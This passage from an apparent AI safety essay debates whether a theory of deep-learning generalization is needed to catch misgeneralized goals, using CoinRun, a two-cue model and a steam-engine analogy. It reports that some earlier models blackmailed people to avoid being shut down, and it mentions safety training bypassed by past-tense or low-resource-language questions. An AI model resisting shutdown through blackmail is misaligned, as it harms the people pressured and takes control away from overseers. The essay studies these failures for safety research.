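The precision needed depends on the stakes and on how often people use the model. If it will handle 100 million requests and its developers accept a 1% chance of a disaster, the disaster rate must be below one in ten billion requests. Establishing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 billion tests without a failure. Simon and colleagues say that the emerging theory of deep learning mainly describes coarse aggregate statistics and favours accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. Such a theory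 can predict loss, but probably not a disaster rate this low.

A forecast can still be useful without estimating this rate. If a theory identifies the situations where the learned goal and the intended one require different actions, developers can test those situations directly. A list of ten candidate goals would be valuable even if nine were wrong, because checking a false alarm takes a few tests, while missing the real proxy could be disastrous. To reward such forecasts, the contest could ask entrants to submit, for each environment, ten levels where they expect the agents to abandon the intended goal. The organisers would count how often these levels expose a proxy, compared with ten levels chosen at random.

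### Is a theory necessary?

Researchers disagree about whether AI safety needs a theory of this kind. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, argues from the history of the steam engine. Engineers had improved it by trial and error, using higher and higher pressures. In 1817 a boiler exploded on a steam vessel at Norwich and killed ten people. A House of Commons committee then recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron, decades before thermodynamics was developed. Hoogland compares the valves and pressure tests to today's guardrails and tests for dangerous capabilities, which he doesn't expect to be enough in the long run.

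Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make the same argument, adding that nuclear power plants could not operate safely without nuclear physics and thermodynamics. In their view, advanced AI could push the world into conditions far from anything in the AI's training data, where a wrong generalization does the most damage.

The steam engine also partly supports the other side, because the committee's remedies came from experience. But the engineers knew that pressure was the quantity to test, and they could raise it above the working level to see whether a boiler held. In CoinRun the corresponding quantity was the position of the coin. Nobody has a complete list of such quantities for a general-purpose language model, which seems the best reason to want a theory.

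*Alignment is not solved*, an early 2026 essay by an Anthropic researcher, gives evidence that empirical methods work on current models. Several earlier models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic trained against this with some example data, some reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for its reward model. The essay reports that the blackmail rate has been essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Results also improved over 2025 on broader audits, in which one model tries to provoke misconduct and another judges the result, although the essay calls these audits very imperfect.

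These are a developer's measurements of its own models, and Anthropic's training targeted a failure that people had already found. The essay also warns that the methods work only while people can read and understand what a model does, and that aligning systems beyond that point remains unsolved. Its author hopes to build a trustworthy model that does alignment research as well as people do, and to let it work on that harder problem. A commenter objects that copies of one model would make the same subtle mistakes, with no independent researchers to catch them.

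*Position* is more critical of correcting models after training. It cites studies in which safety training failed when users asked questions in the past tense or in a language with little training data. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes the middle view that more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

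### Is it attainable?

Other researchers think that a deep understanding of how data shape behaviour is out of reach. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues attribute this view to Dan Hendrycks and Roman Yampolskiy, and say that it favours guardrails and policy over theory. They reply that sparse autoencoders have found interpretable structure in large language models and that larger models may be easier to interpret, but they concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may well be intractable. Their reply also concerns trained models, and finding a feature after training is easier than predicting that it will form.

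Simon and colleagues are more optimistic because researchers know the exact update rule and can record every weight and gradient, so the obstacle is complexity. But their main successes concern quantities such as loss and learning rates. Hoogland notes that even when the loss is predictable, performance on any particular benchmark is much harder to predict.

Hoogland makes limited claims for singular learning theory outside the training distribution. If the data change slightly, the theory gives a first-order correction, proportional to the size of the change. For large changes, he hopes a few further terms will be enough.

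The two-cue model gives a reason for doubt. In that model, gradient descent gave the object with the right colour and the wrong shape a score of 0.6. If the training data include that object with its correct target of −1, the fully trained model scores it −1. This change is the same whether such objects make up 0.01% or 10% of the data, so a correction proportional to their share would not predict it. Limited data and shorter training would make the change more gradual, but the effect of moving a few coins in CoinRun suggests that real agents can also change abruptly.
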